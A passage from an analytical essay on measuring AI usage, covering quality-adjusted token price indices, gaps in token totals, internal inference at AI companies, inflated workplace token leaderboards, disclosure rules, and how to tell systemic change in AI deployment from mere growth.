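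Leaving out the six benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of models (the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998). But it lowered the annual rate by 0.51 when Zhu treated the estimates as exact, and by 0.40 when Zhu used regression calibration. Under the main method, the rate fell by only 0.17, which could be due to chance.

Suppose each extra point of capability doubles a model's price, so models with 1, 2 and 3 points cost $2, $4 and $8. A new model scores 4 points and costs $8. At the old prices it would have cost $16, so the price of that capability has halved. If a revised scale gives the new model 3.5 points and leaves the other scores unchanged, it would have cost $11.31 before, and the fall is only 29%. The new model ranks first on both scales, but the price index depends on how far its score is above the others. Checking that two benchmarks rank models in the same order therefore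 isn't enough to justify using them in a price index.

More favorably, the audit found that Zhu's capability scale correlates at 0.93 with Epoch AI's capability index and is most precise for the leading models, which have the most test results. But most sensible measures would agree this well, and the benchmarks don't establish whether capability is a single quality.

The central estimate is several times the matched-model rate in every cell of the table. This is good evidence that matched-model indices understate the decline, though two of the three intervals without the suspect benchmarks include zero. The size of the decline is much less certain. The main index also counts every listing equally, whether or not anyone buys it. In a simpler version of the hedonic method, applied to 56 models with usage data in 2025, weighting by tokens steepened the annual fall from 1.94 to 3.07. This group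 is too small to establish how much weighting would change the full index.

### The price of a completed task

A task can cost more even when the price per token falls, if the model uses more tokens. At $10 per million tokens, a task that takes 20,000 tokens costs 20 cents. If the price halves but a reasoning model uses 60,000 tokens, the same task costs 30 cents. The OECD policy brief warns that agents could raise the effective cost of AI in this way.

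Zhu tried to measure this by multiplying each model's price by the number of output tokens it needs for a fixed set of tests. The estimated yearly change in the log of the quality-adjusted price per task was 0.31, 0.79 or -0.48, depending on the method and the months covered. The intervals all include zero, so the data don't establish whether completed tasks became cheaper or more expensive.

The main weakness is that the token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu applied to all earlier months, so the data can't show changes in how many tokens a model uses over its lifetime. Zhu also cites a report for Epoch AI by Emberson and Roodman, which estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteen-fold a year since 2023. Zhu's task prices can neither confirm nor refute this estimate, because the report follows the cheapest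 way to reach each level and Zhu's prices cover only 14 of the 87 models the report relies on.

### How much volume does spending buy?

The choice of price index strongly affects any estimate of growth in AI use. If spending triples in a year and the natural log of the price index falls by x, volume grows by a factor of 3 × e^x.

| Price index | Annual fall in log price | Growth in volume if spending triples |
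|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | 0.07 | 3.2-fold |
| Zhu, lowest hedonic estimate | 0.34 | 4.2-fold |
| Zhu, main hedonic estimate | 0.51 | 5.0-fold |
| OECD, language models | about 0.7 | about 6-fold |
| Zhu, highest hedonic estimate | 0.89 | 7.3-fold |
| Korinek and McKelvey, inference | about 2.8 | 48-fold |

The OECD row comes from the policy brief, which reports that quality-adjusted prices for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study that also covered images and audio, found a fall of about 80% in roughly two years. Zhu dates that fall to March 2023 to January 2025, which gives a rate of 0.88 a year. The OECD's results are within Zhu's range, but they cover different periods and partly different products, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

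According to *AIKoD data*, the OECD combines several benchmarks into a weighted average and collects list prices from 51 cloud providers. It weights input prices at 75% and output prices at 25%, then adjusts for reasoning tokens that users pay for but don't see. The published formula for this adjustment seems to be inverted, because it multiplies the output price by the ratio of visible output to total output, which is less than one. For a model that charges $2 for input and $10 for output and writes four hidden tokens for each visible one, the formula gives a weighted price of $2. Using the inverse ratio gives $14, which reflects what the user pays for visible text. The mistake may be only in the description, but if the OECD's calculations follow the published formula, its index makes reasoning models look far too cheap and probably overstates the fall in prices.

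Korinek and McKelvey's result is far outside the range of the others. They sort models into tiers of capability, take the cheapest model in each tier and chain the monthly price changes with the Fisher formula. A new tier enters the index one month late. They find that the price per token falls by 97% a year, or 35-fold. They then adjust for answers becoming about 2.2 times as long each year, which reduces the fall to 16-fold.

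People often don't buy the cheapest model. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of the same measured intelligence, yet their share of OpenRouter's tokens stayed below 30% in 2025. If a cheap open model enters a tier, the minimum price can collapse while most customers pay the same as before. But this can't explain the whole difference, because in Zhu's later data the logarithm of the price of the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability fell by only 0.46 or 0.84 a year, depending on the level. The earlier period, the tiers and the source of the prices may account for the rest.

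The choice of formula also affects the growth figure. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that in 2024 the quality-adjusted output of inference grew by 3,798% and that of training by 782%. They use the Laspeyres method to put total AI production growth at 2,290%, the simple average of the two, because each accounts for half of spending. With the same figures, the Fisher and Törnqvist indices would both give about 1,750%.

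Korinek and McKelvey use a chained Fisher index for what they call "AI GDP", the value that the AI sector adds after paying for electricity and labour. In current dollars, it rises from $42 billion in 2023 to $251 billion in 2025. In 2023 dollars, it reaches $31 trillion, about as much as the whole US economy produces in a year. The constant-price series is useful for growth rates, but its level can't be compared with the size of other industries, because customers would never have bought so much AI at 2023 prices.

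Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that better benchmark scores may not bring equal gains in economic value, for instance because people use very capable models for simple jobs. If a user moves the same translation work to a model with twice the capability and gets equally good results, quality-adjusted volume rises but the user gains nothing.

### Price, computation, capability or harm

Price is only one possible weight. With fixed weights, growth in the first example depends on a single ratio r, the weight of a large-model token relative to a small-model one:

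growth = (300 + 10r) ÷ (90 + 10r).

| Weight | Question it answers | Ratio r | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain total) | How many tokens do models process? | 1 | 3.1-fold |
| Price | How much is the volume worth to buyers at constant prices? | 100 | 1.19-fold |
| Computation | How much work does the hardware do? | 10 | 2.11-fold |
| Capability | How much capability is in use? | 2 | 2.91-fold |
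| Potential for harm | How much could go wrong? | 1,000 | 1.02-fold |

The price ratio comes from the example, and the last three ratios are invented. Small-model tokens grew 3.33-fold and large-model tokens stayed flat, so the index's growth must fall between those two, and the weights can put it almost anywhere in that range.

The case for price weights is that a buyer who can choose between models presumably pays ten times as much only for something worth about ten times as much to them. List prices are a poor guide to worth when developers subsidise them. For example, one of two equally good models might cost $4 and the other $2 because its developer is selling below cost to win customers. If 100 units of use move from the first to the second, the quantity index falls by half, although users get the same output. Large customers also negotiate discounts, and free use gets a weight of zero.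 A single model can also have several prices. Zhu found one that had a discounted price at launch, a separate standard price and resellers' prices.

The 90% price gap between open and closed models shows why price weights are disputed. If buyers pay more for closed models because they are more reliable or easier to use, price weights capture qualities that benchmarks miss. But if the gap comes mainly from market power or the effort of switching suppliers, the weights overstate the importance of closed models. Demirer and colleagues interpret the low share of open models as a sign of real differences between products, though their data can't rule out market power or the effort of switching.

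Weighting by computation avoids these problems because the number of operations doesn't depend on what anyone charges. H100-equivalents similarly weight chips by performance. These weights suit questions about hardware or electricity, but they measure the computation used rather than what it produces. If better software halves the operations per token, an index with up-to-date weights falls by half even though users get the same answers.

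Weighting by capability would emphasize what models can do, but capability scales, including Zhu's, have no natural zero. Adding ten points to every model's value would change a capability-weighted total, though not the hedonic index. With values of 1 for the small model and 2 for the large one, the total in the example grows 2.91-fold, while with values of 11 and 12 it grows 3.08-fold. An analyst could use the hedonic equation to convert capability into dollars, but the result would again be a price weight, with all the problems of list prices.

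Extra capability is also worth more in some uses than in others. On OpenRouter, programmers mostly choose models close to the best available, while people who use AI for translation or role-play choose much weaker ones, according to Demirer and colleagues. An index that applied the same capability weight to every use would overstate the value of moving a translation job to a leading model.

Weights based on potential harm would be the most relevant for safety. The weight of each kind of use would be the chance that something goes wrong multiplied by the damage if it does, as in the earlier formula for actions. But there are too few serious incidents to estimate either number well, and both depend on who uses the model and what tools it has. It is also unclear whether large models should get the greater weight. A leading model may be able to do more damage, but a small open-weight model can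 run without monitoring or safeguards. If a small-model token were ten times as risky as a large-model one, the index in the example would grow 3.31-fold instead of by 2%.

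## What the totals leave out

Use that nobody records gets a weight of zero in every index, whichever weights the analyst chooses. Its effect on growth depends on how coverage changes:

measured growth = real growth × (new coverage ÷ old coverage).

A total that always misses the same share of use is too low but still shows the correct growth rate. If coverage stays at 60% while real use doubles, the total doubles too. If coverage falls from 80% to 60%, the same doubling looks like 1.5-fold growth, and if coverage rises from 60% to 80%, it looks like 2.7-fold growth.

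### Private hardware, phones and hidden use

No provider's token count covers open-weight models that companies run on their own servers. This gap affects small models most. Aubakirova and colleagues found that small open-weight models were losing share on OpenRouter, but they warn that people are especially likely to run these models on their own hardware. Total use of small models may have grown even as their share on the platform fell. The researchers therefore ask readers to treat their findings as observations about one platform, although their methods section calls OpenRouter a "representative lens" on how people use language models.

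In an invented example, OpenRouter processes 40 units of tokens with small open-weight models and 60 with larger models, while people process another 60 with small models on their own machines. A year later, OpenRouter processes 40 units with small models and 120 with larger ones, and people process 260 with small models on their own machines. The small models' share of OpenRouter's tokens has fallen from 40% to 25%, but their share of all the tokens in the example has risen from 63% to 71%.

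Private hardware makes most sense for firms with enough work to keep it busy, so the heaviest users may be the first to leave hosted services. Public totals would then understate growth. They could overstate it if the best open-weight models became too large for most private hardware, because users of those models would return to hosted services and the totals would rise even if AI use had not grown.

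Phones and laptops are harder still to cover, because a model that runs on the device needs no server and produces no bill. If a billion phones each processed 10,000 tokens a day with a model of 3 billion parameters, together they would process 300 trillion tokens in 30 days, about 9% of Google's monthly total in May 2026. But at two operations per parameter per token, about 350 H100s running at peak speed could do the same computation. Leaving phones out could therefore distort a token total while hardly affecting a compute total. If a phone maker moved a feature from its servers to the device, public token totals would fall even though people used the feature as before.

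Deliberately hidden use is missing from some totals and miscounted in others. A user who spreads requests over hundreds of fake accounts still adds the right number of tokens to the provider's total, but inflates the number of accounts. A group that runs a model on smuggled chips adds nothing to token totals, although the chips may already be counted in the manufacturer's sales. A company can also misstate which model it serves to customers, which distorts the recorded mix of models but not the token count. If investigators get better at finding hidden use, recorded use will jump, and readers could easily mistake the jump for a wave of misuse.

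### Use inside AI companies

Totals that cover only customers leave out AI companies' use of their own models, which often starts before anyone else has access. If a company uses 80 units of computation to run models for customers and 20 for its own staff and agents, and a year later uses 100 for customers and 50 internally, the customer total grows by 25%, total inference by 50%, and internal use by 150%. A company that moves chips from customers to its own research to speed it up could report a decline in customer use while its own use of AI was rising.

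*Measuring AI R&D Automation* compares internal inference with inference for customers as part of its metric for the distribution of computation. The ratio of the two helps to distinguish automation from ordinary growth. Growth tends to raise both, because a company with more customers also has more staff who use its models. The first two changes below show the difference, and the third shows how the ratio can mislead (all figures are invented).

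| | Start | Company doubles in size | Research agents do more | Customer models become leaner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal inference | 20 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Inference for customers | 100 | 200 | 200 | 50 |
| Ratio | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

In the last column, better software halves the computation needed to serve customers, so the ratio doubles even though neither customers nor researchers use AI any differently. The paper acknowledges that efficiency gains, market conditions and investor pressure can all change the allocation. Publishing tokens and requests alongside computation would help identify such cases.

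The paper rates the feasibility of this metric as "moderate to high". The main task is to sort computation by purpose. One program could label the jobs that staff submit to a computing cluster, and another could classify the logs of internal agents and chats.

Companies may classify the same work differently. During some kinds of training, a model generates large numbers of answers and learns from their scores. One company might count this computation as training and another as internal inference. A company's figures may also leave out computation it buys. If a laboratory's researchers use a rival's coding agent, the rival counts the computation as service to a customer, so the laboratory's own ratio stays low however much research the agent does. Comparisons over time within one company are safer than comparisons between companies, provided that the company keeps its definitions the same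 and reports what it buys.

A second metric in the paper, the capital share, is the share of research and development spending that goes to computing. It is easier to calculate, since companies already keep these accounts for budgets and taxes, and the paper rates its feasibility as high. But it is also easier to misread. If computing accounts for $6 billion of $10 billion in spending, the share is 60%, and an additional $2 billion training run raises it to 67% without automating anything. The distribution of computation would show that the extra spending went to training.

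Both metrics describe automation that has already happened, and they could miss the most important step. If agents do almost all research tasks but progress still depends on people choosing the direction, automating that last task might greatly accelerate research with little change in internal inference. The paper therefore recommends combining these metrics with others, such as how researchers spend their time and how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions.

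Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a different figure, the proportion of internal inference that runs on "internally deployed models". A company would report the average for the month before publication, measured in operations, chip-hours or tokens. This proportion would stay the same if all internal inference grew tenfold. The choice of unit could also change the result, since a large internal model may account for a small share of tokens but most of the computation.

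The category needs a clearer boundary. Charnock and colleagues define it by task, so it includes any model that does AI research or maintains core systems, even if customers can use the same model. But they also describe the proposed figure as a comparison with "public models", which would put a public model that writes research code outside the category.

### When tokens become a target

Companies mostly choose which figures to publish. Google announces its token total at a conference, but the best figure for AI use by Meta's staff comes from an internal leaderboard that became public through the press. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The leaderboard disappeared two days after the first report, and a notice gave the reason as the sharing of its data outside the company.

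Companies may also have an incentive to publicize some figures and understate others. A company has reason to publish a fast-growing token total, because investors may take it as a sign of demand. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that companies might understate how much of their research is automated, because a high level could attract regulation. An outsider comparing the two published figures could conclude that customer use was growing faster than internal use when the reverse was true.

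China's National Data Administration both promotes the AI industry and publishes the national token count. *China's AI token usage jumps over 1,000-fold in two years* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the agency's head, Liu Liehong, expects AI-related industries to exceed 10 trillion yuan ($1.4 trillion) by the end of the 2026–2030 planning period. That forecast is for the industry's size in yuan, not for a number of tokens. The article adds that no independent data were immediately available to verify the token figures. Xinhua's *Smart economy gains steam in China as token calls skyrocket* (2026), which also mentions the government's new call for a "smart economy", calls tokens a "barometer" of the industry's development. All this gives officials and companies a reason to prefer broad definitions, though it doesn't show that anyone has inflated the count.

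The clearest cases of inflated totals in 2026 come from workplaces. Meta's leaderboard, called "Claudeonomics" after Anthropic's model, ranked the top 250 users and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Some employees left agents running for hours to raise their totals. The Decoder gives the same account, but both accounts rely on reporting by The Information, so neither independently confirms the other. In May, Fortune (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Amazon employees were giving the company's internal AI tool trivial tasks to climb a similar leaderboard. In *The Pulse*, Gergely describes developers at Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce who deliberately waste tokens because they treat measures of AI use as targets.

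Such a total can depend heavily on a few people. Meta's leaderboard covered more than 85,000 employees, who averaged about 700 million tokens each over the 30 days. The top employee used 281 billion, about 400 times the average. At OpenAI, which also has a leaderboard, one user reached 210 billion in a week. That averages about 350,000 tokens a second, so it must have come from many agents working in parallel or rereading long texts. Neither person's total measures how useful the work was.

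Supporters of heavy use argue that tokens are cheap next to the work they produce. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer spends as much on tokens as the engineer's own salary and is five to ten times as productive. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that process tokens, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 used less than $250,000 worth of tokens a year. Bosworth may be right about his best engineer, but that one case doesn't show that other engineers would improve by using more tokens.

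Fortune (2026) reported that Meta and Amazon had abandoned their internal tracking by July, after employees used agents for useless tasks. Meta had earlier told Munis that the employee who built its leaderboard took it down voluntarily. Dave Treadwell, an Amazon executive, reportedly told staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped employees' spending on tokens, though a budget can also run out because people find the tools useful.

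Padding probably has little effect on the largest totals. Meta's 60 trillion tokens equal about two-thirds of what OpenRouter processed in April 2026, but less than 2% of what Google processed in a month. If a quarter of Meta's tokens were padding (an invented share), the padding would equal less than 0.5% of Google's total. A smaller provider with Meta as a customer could see its total rise noticeably and then fall when the contest ended, even though the amount of useful work had hardly changed.

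Comparing tokens with output makes padding easier to detect. Xinhua describes a company in Guizhou whose daily token use rose from just under 3 billion in January to nearly 12 billion in April, while its orders rose from just under 70,000 to over 280,000. In both months, it used roughly 43,000 tokens per order, so the rise in tokens doesn't look like padding. This is a single company in a favourable news story, but any firm could make the same comparison.

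### What fuller reporting would take

Much of the data for better totals already exists. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or control how people use trained models. The most basic is a usage record for each request, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all produce when they serve models to customers. These records list input and output tokens, and the providers also count cached input and hidden reasoning separately. A monthly total could therefore be broken down by kind of token, but most published totals aren't.

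No single group of companies could report everything.

| Who reports | What they could count | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that run models for customers | Requests and tokens, by model and kind | Use on private hardware and devices |
| AI developers | Internal inference, by purpose | Models bought from rivals, unless they add them |
| Cloud companies | Chip-hours rented, including for open-weight models | What customers use the chips for |
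| Chip companies | Chips delivered, by buyer | Idle, resold and smuggled chips |
| Phone and laptop makers | On-device use by people who agree to share it | Everyone else |

When each token is counted once, where the model runs, chip deliveries could be used to check how much computing capacity the token statistics cover. If manufacturers had delivered 20 million H100-equivalents and the reporting companies accounted for 13 million, up to 35% of capacity would be outside the statistics. That figure would be an upper limit, not an estimate of unreported use, because some of the other 7 million might be idle or in transit.

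National totals would also need a rule for assigning each request to a country. Providers can often record the region that handled a request, but Ansari points out that this does not identify the physical chip that processed it. The customer may also be in another country. A request sent from Paris and run in Virginia could count as French use in adoption statistics or as American processing in electricity statistics.

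Figures for energy use per request are much further from being available. Ansari rates the idea as speculative and found no provider that reports them. Data centres have power meters, but dividing their readings among thousands of simultaneous requests would require a common method.

Reports also need checking. Some chips can run a model in a protected area and produce a signed statement about the software that ran there. An auditor could compare these statements with the company's records. The hardware exists, but providers haven't connected it to ordinary AI services, which Ansari expects to take two to three years. Proving mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing the model or the input, is probably five to ten years away.

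Researchers use the term "ecosystem monitoring" for broader efforts to track hardware, models and agents after release. These efforts can include usage studies, identifiers for agents, and watermarks that help trace copies of an open-weight model. With such tools, researchers could detect that a model was spreading through private hardware even when nobody could count its tokens. But someone who wants to hide a model can try to remove the watermark, so finding no trace of the model would be weak evidence that nobody was using it.

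### Objections and replies

The privacy objection is strongest when a regulator asks for individual records, which can show who uses AI, how much and at what hours, even if they contain no text. Ansari notes that monitoring each request affects users' privacy more directly than monitoring training runs, and that the law is less developed than the technology. A statistical total doesn't require sharing individual records, because each provider could add up its own tokens and send only monthly sums. Aubakirova and colleagues analysed billions of requests without seeing their content. Sorting use by purpose is more intrusive, because a program has to read at least part of the text. A small sample of users who agree to take part would reduce this problem but might not represent other users.

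Companies may also object that the figures reveal trade secrets. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* rates data on computation as highly sensitive, because they show both a company's resources and how productively it uses them. In 2024, many leading developers stopped publishing the amount of computation used for pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. Charnock and colleagues add that a change in how a company allocates its computation could alert competitors to a new model well before release. A visible shift towards internal use might also lead rivals to automate their own research faster.

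Reporting an index instead of an amount would protect some of this information. A company could set its internal inference to 100 in the first year and report 250 in the next. Outsiders would see the growth without learning the amount. But they couldn't combine the indices into a total for all companies, because that would require knowing how much inference each company ran in the first year.

If companies reported their figures in bands, the figures could still be roughly added. With bands of 1–3, 3–10 and 10–30 trillion inference tokens a day, one company in each band would give a total between 14 and 43 trillion. But the reports would not show growth within a band. A rise from 3.1 to 9.9 trillion would leave a company's report unchanged, while a rise from 9.9 to 10.1 trillion would move it into a higher band. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar bands for autonomy, with developers stating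 whether agents usually work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days.

More precise totals would require a body that companies trust with the exact figures. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends that governments build systems for confidential reporting and possibly publish only industry-wide aggregates. A statistical agency could do this, but the industry's small size makes it hard to keep each company's figures confidential. If only two companies report, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. With five, the largest could still make a good guess at the next largest company's figure. Delays, rounding and wider categories would help, but would make the statistics less timely or detailed. For the most sensitive figures, Charnock and colleagues propose reports to regulators or to third parties bound by confidentiality agreements. Anthropic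 has already shared internal materials with METR for a review of the risks its models pose.

Cost is a stronger objection to detailed categories than to basic totals. Providers need most of the records behind basic totals for billing, but detailed categories require new software, common definitions and regular audits. Small providers could report less often or in less detail, though this would lower coverage if much of the market moved to them.

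The hardest objection to answer is that users can evade measurement. Ansari tests each method against twelve combinations of an adversary's role and capability, and finds none adequate against a highly capable state that runs models itself. Usage records work well only when the company that produces them cooperates. A reporting rule could push use out of view if firms moved to private hardware or split their operations to stay below a threshold. Measured growth would then fall partly because of the rule. The loss might be tolerable for economic statistics if most use remained visible, but it could matter much more for safety, because the people with the strongest reasons to hide may also do the most harm.

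### What the law requires

None of the rules that Ansari or Charnock and colleagues review clearly requires a company to publish its total tokens, agents or inference computing. The EU AI Act is in force, but its threshold of 10²⁵ operations applies to training. Ansari finds that the Act does not address inference, and neither do a revoked US executive order and Britain's non-binding guidance. The EU threshold therefore doesn't depend on how many people use a model, and a model that serves a billion people can fall below it.

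Some rules cover use inside AI companies. According to Charnock and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to submit quarterly summaries of these assessments. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks for a description of how a model has been used, including in the development of other models. Neither specifies which facts a company has to disclose. A company could probably satisfy the Code's request by stating that its staff use a model for coding and research, without saying whether the model processes a billion tokens a day or a trillion.

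A Chinese state body has published a national total of 21.1 quadrillion tokens for 2025. Xinhua attributes the figure to a national survey of data resources, but doesn't say whether companies had to take part. If the survey was voluntary, some of the growth in later editions could come from companies that had not answered before.

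## Telling systemic change from growth

Fuller reporting would make the totals more accurate, but even an accurate total doesn't show why it doubled. People may be doing twice as much of what they already did with AI, or they may have started to rely on it for different things and with less supervision.

Systemic change is a change in how the parts of the deployment ecosystem relate to each other, mainly in who acts (a person or an agent), through which tools and platforms, with how much oversight, and who depends on whom. Growth is only an increase in a total. The two often happen together, but either can happen alone.

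A translation service can grow without systemic change. If it grows from 100,000 customers to a million, who use the same mix of models and check translations as carefully as before, tokens, requests and compute all rise tenfold while every relation stays the same.

Systemic change without growth is easier to miss. Suppose 100 insurers each use their own model to assess claims, and an employee approves every payment. Then they all switch to the same outside model and let agents pay claims without approval. If the number of claims and the work per claim stay the same, so do the total numbers of tokens, agents and actions. But one faulty update could now cause wrong payments at all 100 insurers, with nobody checking them first.

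*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) studies risks that emerge when AI systems interact, with scenarios for smart power grids and social welfare. On a power grid, for example, a million household agents that all wait for the cheapest hour could create a new peak in demand, even though each one works correctly.

Shares are better evidence of systemic change than totals, because uniform growth leaves shares unchanged. *How are AI agents used?* reports that action tools rose from 27% to 65% of agent tool downloads. If downloads of every kind of tool had grown 175-fold, that share would have stayed at 27%. The share of new tool servers showing signs of AI help in their development also rose, from 6% to 62%, which suggests a change in who makes agents' tools.

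Downloads are only a rough guide to use. The 62% doesn't measure how much of the work AI did, because a server counts as AI-assisted if its public record contains a single sign of a coding agent, such as a configuration file. A person may still have done most of the work. The share would also rise if coding agents started to label their contributions more often, but the increase is large enough that labelling probably doesn't explain all of it.

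### Acceleration without a faster part

The growth rate of a total can rise even if the growth rate of each part does not. In the following example, a large part grows by a factor of 1.5 each year and a small part by a factor of ten.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, slow part | 100 | 150 | 225 | 337.5 |
| Small, fast part | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Total | 101 | 160 | 325 | 1,337.5 |
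| Growth of total over the year | | 1.6-fold | 2.0-fold | 4.1-fold |
| Fast part's share of total | 1% | 6% | 31% | 75% |

The total's growth is the average of the two growth factors, weighted by each part's share at the start of the year. In the third year, that is

0.692 × 1.5 + 0.308 × 10 ≈ 4.1.

The growth factors never change, but the fast part's share rises, so the average moves towards ten.

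The general result is simplest with continuous growth rates. Write gᵢ for the growth rate of part i and sᵢ for its share of the total. The total then grows at the rate

G = Σ sᵢgᵢ.

A part that grows faster than the total gains share, at the rate sᵢ(gᵢ − G). If each gᵢ is constant, the growth rate of the total therefore changes at the rate

dG/dt = Σ sᵢ(gᵢ − G)gᵢ = Σ sᵢ(gᵢ − G)².

The last expression is the share-weighted variance of the parts' growth rates. (The two sums are equal because Σ sᵢ(gᵢ − G) is zero.) A variance can't be negative, so the total accelerates whenever its parts grow at different constant rates. In the example, the acceleration is greatest after about 2.4 years, when the parts are equally large. It then fades as the total approaches tenfold annual growth.

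Something similar happened on OpenRouter. In the records that Borri and colleagues obtained, total tokens grew 3.5-fold between December 2025 and April 2026, then 4.2-fold between April and August. Agentic tokens slowed from 8.8-fold to 5.5-fold growth, while other tokens sped up from 2.1-fold to 2.6-fold. If agentic tokens had still had their December share of 21.5% in April, growth in the later period would have been

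0.215 × 5.5 + 0.785 × 2.6 ≈ 3.2-fold,

and the total would have slowed. The acceleration therefore depended on the larger share of agentic tokens. That doesn't make it meaningless, since the move to agents is itself a systemic change. But the move had begun long before the total accelerated, so anyone who watched only the total learned of it late.

### Forecasting from the parts

Because of this effect, extrapolating each part and adding the results works better than extrapolating the total. At the end of year 2, applying the total's latest growth factor to 325 units gives a forecast of 660 for year 3. Extrapolating the parts gives the correct figure of 1,337.5.

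The method fails when the parts stop growing at their old rates, and a part that grows tenfold a year can't do so for long. At the old rates, the total in the example would be about 9,900 times its starting level by year 6. If computing capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, it would be 309 times its starting level by then, so each unit of use would have to take about 1/32 as much computing. Anyone forecasting from the parts therefore needs to check the result against the supply of chips and electricity and the number of customers.

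One part can also grow by taking work from another. If people give agents jobs that they used to give chatbots, extrapolating both trends counts some of the same future jobs twice. A part that doesn't exist yet has no trend to extrapolate, although developers' activity can give some warning. *How are AI agents used?* reports that an unofficial Google Calendar tool for agents appeared on GitHub in December 2024. Anthropic built such a tool into its product about four months later, and OpenAI about eight months later.

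Splitting a total into more parts and extrapolating each one raises the long-run forecast, even when the parts' growth rates differ only by chance. Suppose two kinds of use start at 50 units each. By chance, one stays flat for a year while the other doubles, so the total grows from 100 to 150. Extrapolating the total for three more years gives 506 units, but extrapolating the parts gives 50 + 800 = 850. Analysts should therefore treat kinds of use separately only if there is a reason for their growth to differ, or if the difference has lasted for several periods.

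### Testing for a break

A sudden jump in a total can come from a new definition, a new company in the data, a product launch or a lasting change in how people use AI, and each of these causes produces a different pattern.

| Cause | Same definition and same companies | After the jump | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| New definition | No jump | Growth returns to its old rate | No jump |
| New reporter | No jump | Growth usually returns to near its old rate | Jump only if they add the same company |
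| Product launch | Jump, mostly in one product | Growth often slows once users have switched | Requests and users of that product also rise |
| Lasting shift in use | Rise at several companies | The new growth rate or mix persists | Ratios between measures change too |

The most useful test is to recalculate the total with the old definition and the same companies. Say ten companies report 140 units in March, and the June total is 300. Four companies that weren't in the March data account for 90 of these units, and the original ten have added 40 units of cached input that they previously left out. Then

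300 − 90 − 40 = 170 units

are comparable with March. Comparable growth is 21%, while the headline figure is 114%. The jump in China's daily token count to 500 trillion can't be tested this way because nobody has published the necessary breakdown.

If the jump remains after this test, the next step is to remove the product or company that grew most from the total. If removing one new product returns the total to its old trend, the jump probably reflects that product's launch. But a launch can also begin a systemic change, for instance if it persuades millions of people to let agents make purchases. Data from several months later can help distinguish the two, because people who were only trying the product will have stopped by then.

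Random variation can also look like a break, especially when analysts check many indicators often. Sarma and colleagues recommend monitoring systems that can detect discontinuities in real time, since annual assessments would be too slow if AI advances quickly. But if an agency checks 20 indicators every week, with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time, it will get about ten false alarms a year, compared with two or three if it checks monthly. A sensible compromise is to check often but require a second sign, such as a jump in a related measure, before treating an alarm as a break.

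### Ratios and concentration

Ratios between totals can reveal a shift that no single total shows. In the invented example below, tokens double in both cases.

| | Start | Growth only | Shift to agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per day | 10 trillion | 20 trillion | 20 trillion |
| Computing in use (H100e) | 100,000 | 200,000 | 150,000 |
| Users | 10 million | 20 million | 10 million |
| Running agents | 100,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
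| Actions per day | 50 million | 100 million | 300 million |
| Tokens per H100e per day | 100 million | 100 million | 133 million |
| Actions per million tokens | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Running agents per 1,000 users | 10 | 10 | 40 |

When all the indicators grow at the same rate, the ratios between them stay constant. In the last column, each user has four times as many agents running, and the agents take three times as many actions per token. An analyst would have good reason to ask whether people still check what the agents do.

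No single ratio proves that a change is systemic rather than growth. Tokens per unit of compute rise if agents reread more cached text, but also if software improves or people choose smaller models. Actions per token can fall while agents become more independent, because they may reason for longer before each step. Agents per user is an average, so a few people with thousands of agents each can raise it while most people's use stays the same. The two totals in a ratio must also cover the same companies and users. Dividing one company's tokens by the whole industry's chips would make that company's gain in market share look like a technical change.

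Other measures describe how evenly use is spread. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which economists use to measure market concentration, is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share. It approaches zero when there are many tiny suppliers and reaches 10,000 when there is only one. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would have the same index.

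We can calculate it for the coding agents that helped to build tool servers. According to *How are AI agents used?*, Anthropic's Claude accounted for 68.6% of AI-assisted servers, Cursor for 9.2%, GitHub's Copilot for 9.1% and OpenAI's Codex for 6.0%. This gives

68.6² + 9.2² + 9.1² + 6.0² ≈ 4,909.

The remaining 7.1% can add at most 50, so the market was about as concentrated as one with two equal suppliers. A flaw that Claude tends to introduce into code could therefore affect a large share of the tools that other agents use. But these are shares of servers, and the most popular servers may have a different mix.

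The result depends on the layer at which shares are measured. In the insurance example, the 100 insurers might each buy a different claims product, all running on the same model. If the insurers are equally large, the HHI is 100 for products and 10,000 for models. Concentration among the cloud companies that run the model could differ from both. *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, includes a case study of this layered supply chain. A high HHI matters less if customers can switch suppliers within hours, and the board recommends watching both how critical a supplier is and how easily a bank could replace it.

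Even a low HHI doesn't guarantee independent behaviour, because different models may react to the same news in the same way. Suppose each of 1,000 trading agents has a 10% chance of selling an asset on any day. If they decide independently, about 100 sell each day, usually between 80 and 120. If they all decide alike, then on average nobody sells on nine days out of ten and all 1,000 sell on the other. Both cases average 100 sales a day, so long-run totals would look much the same, but daily sales vary far more when the agents act alike.

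The Financial Stability Board surveyed its members and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most respondents collect data on AI adoption, but few collect data on correlated behaviour caused by AI.

### The Hugging Face incident

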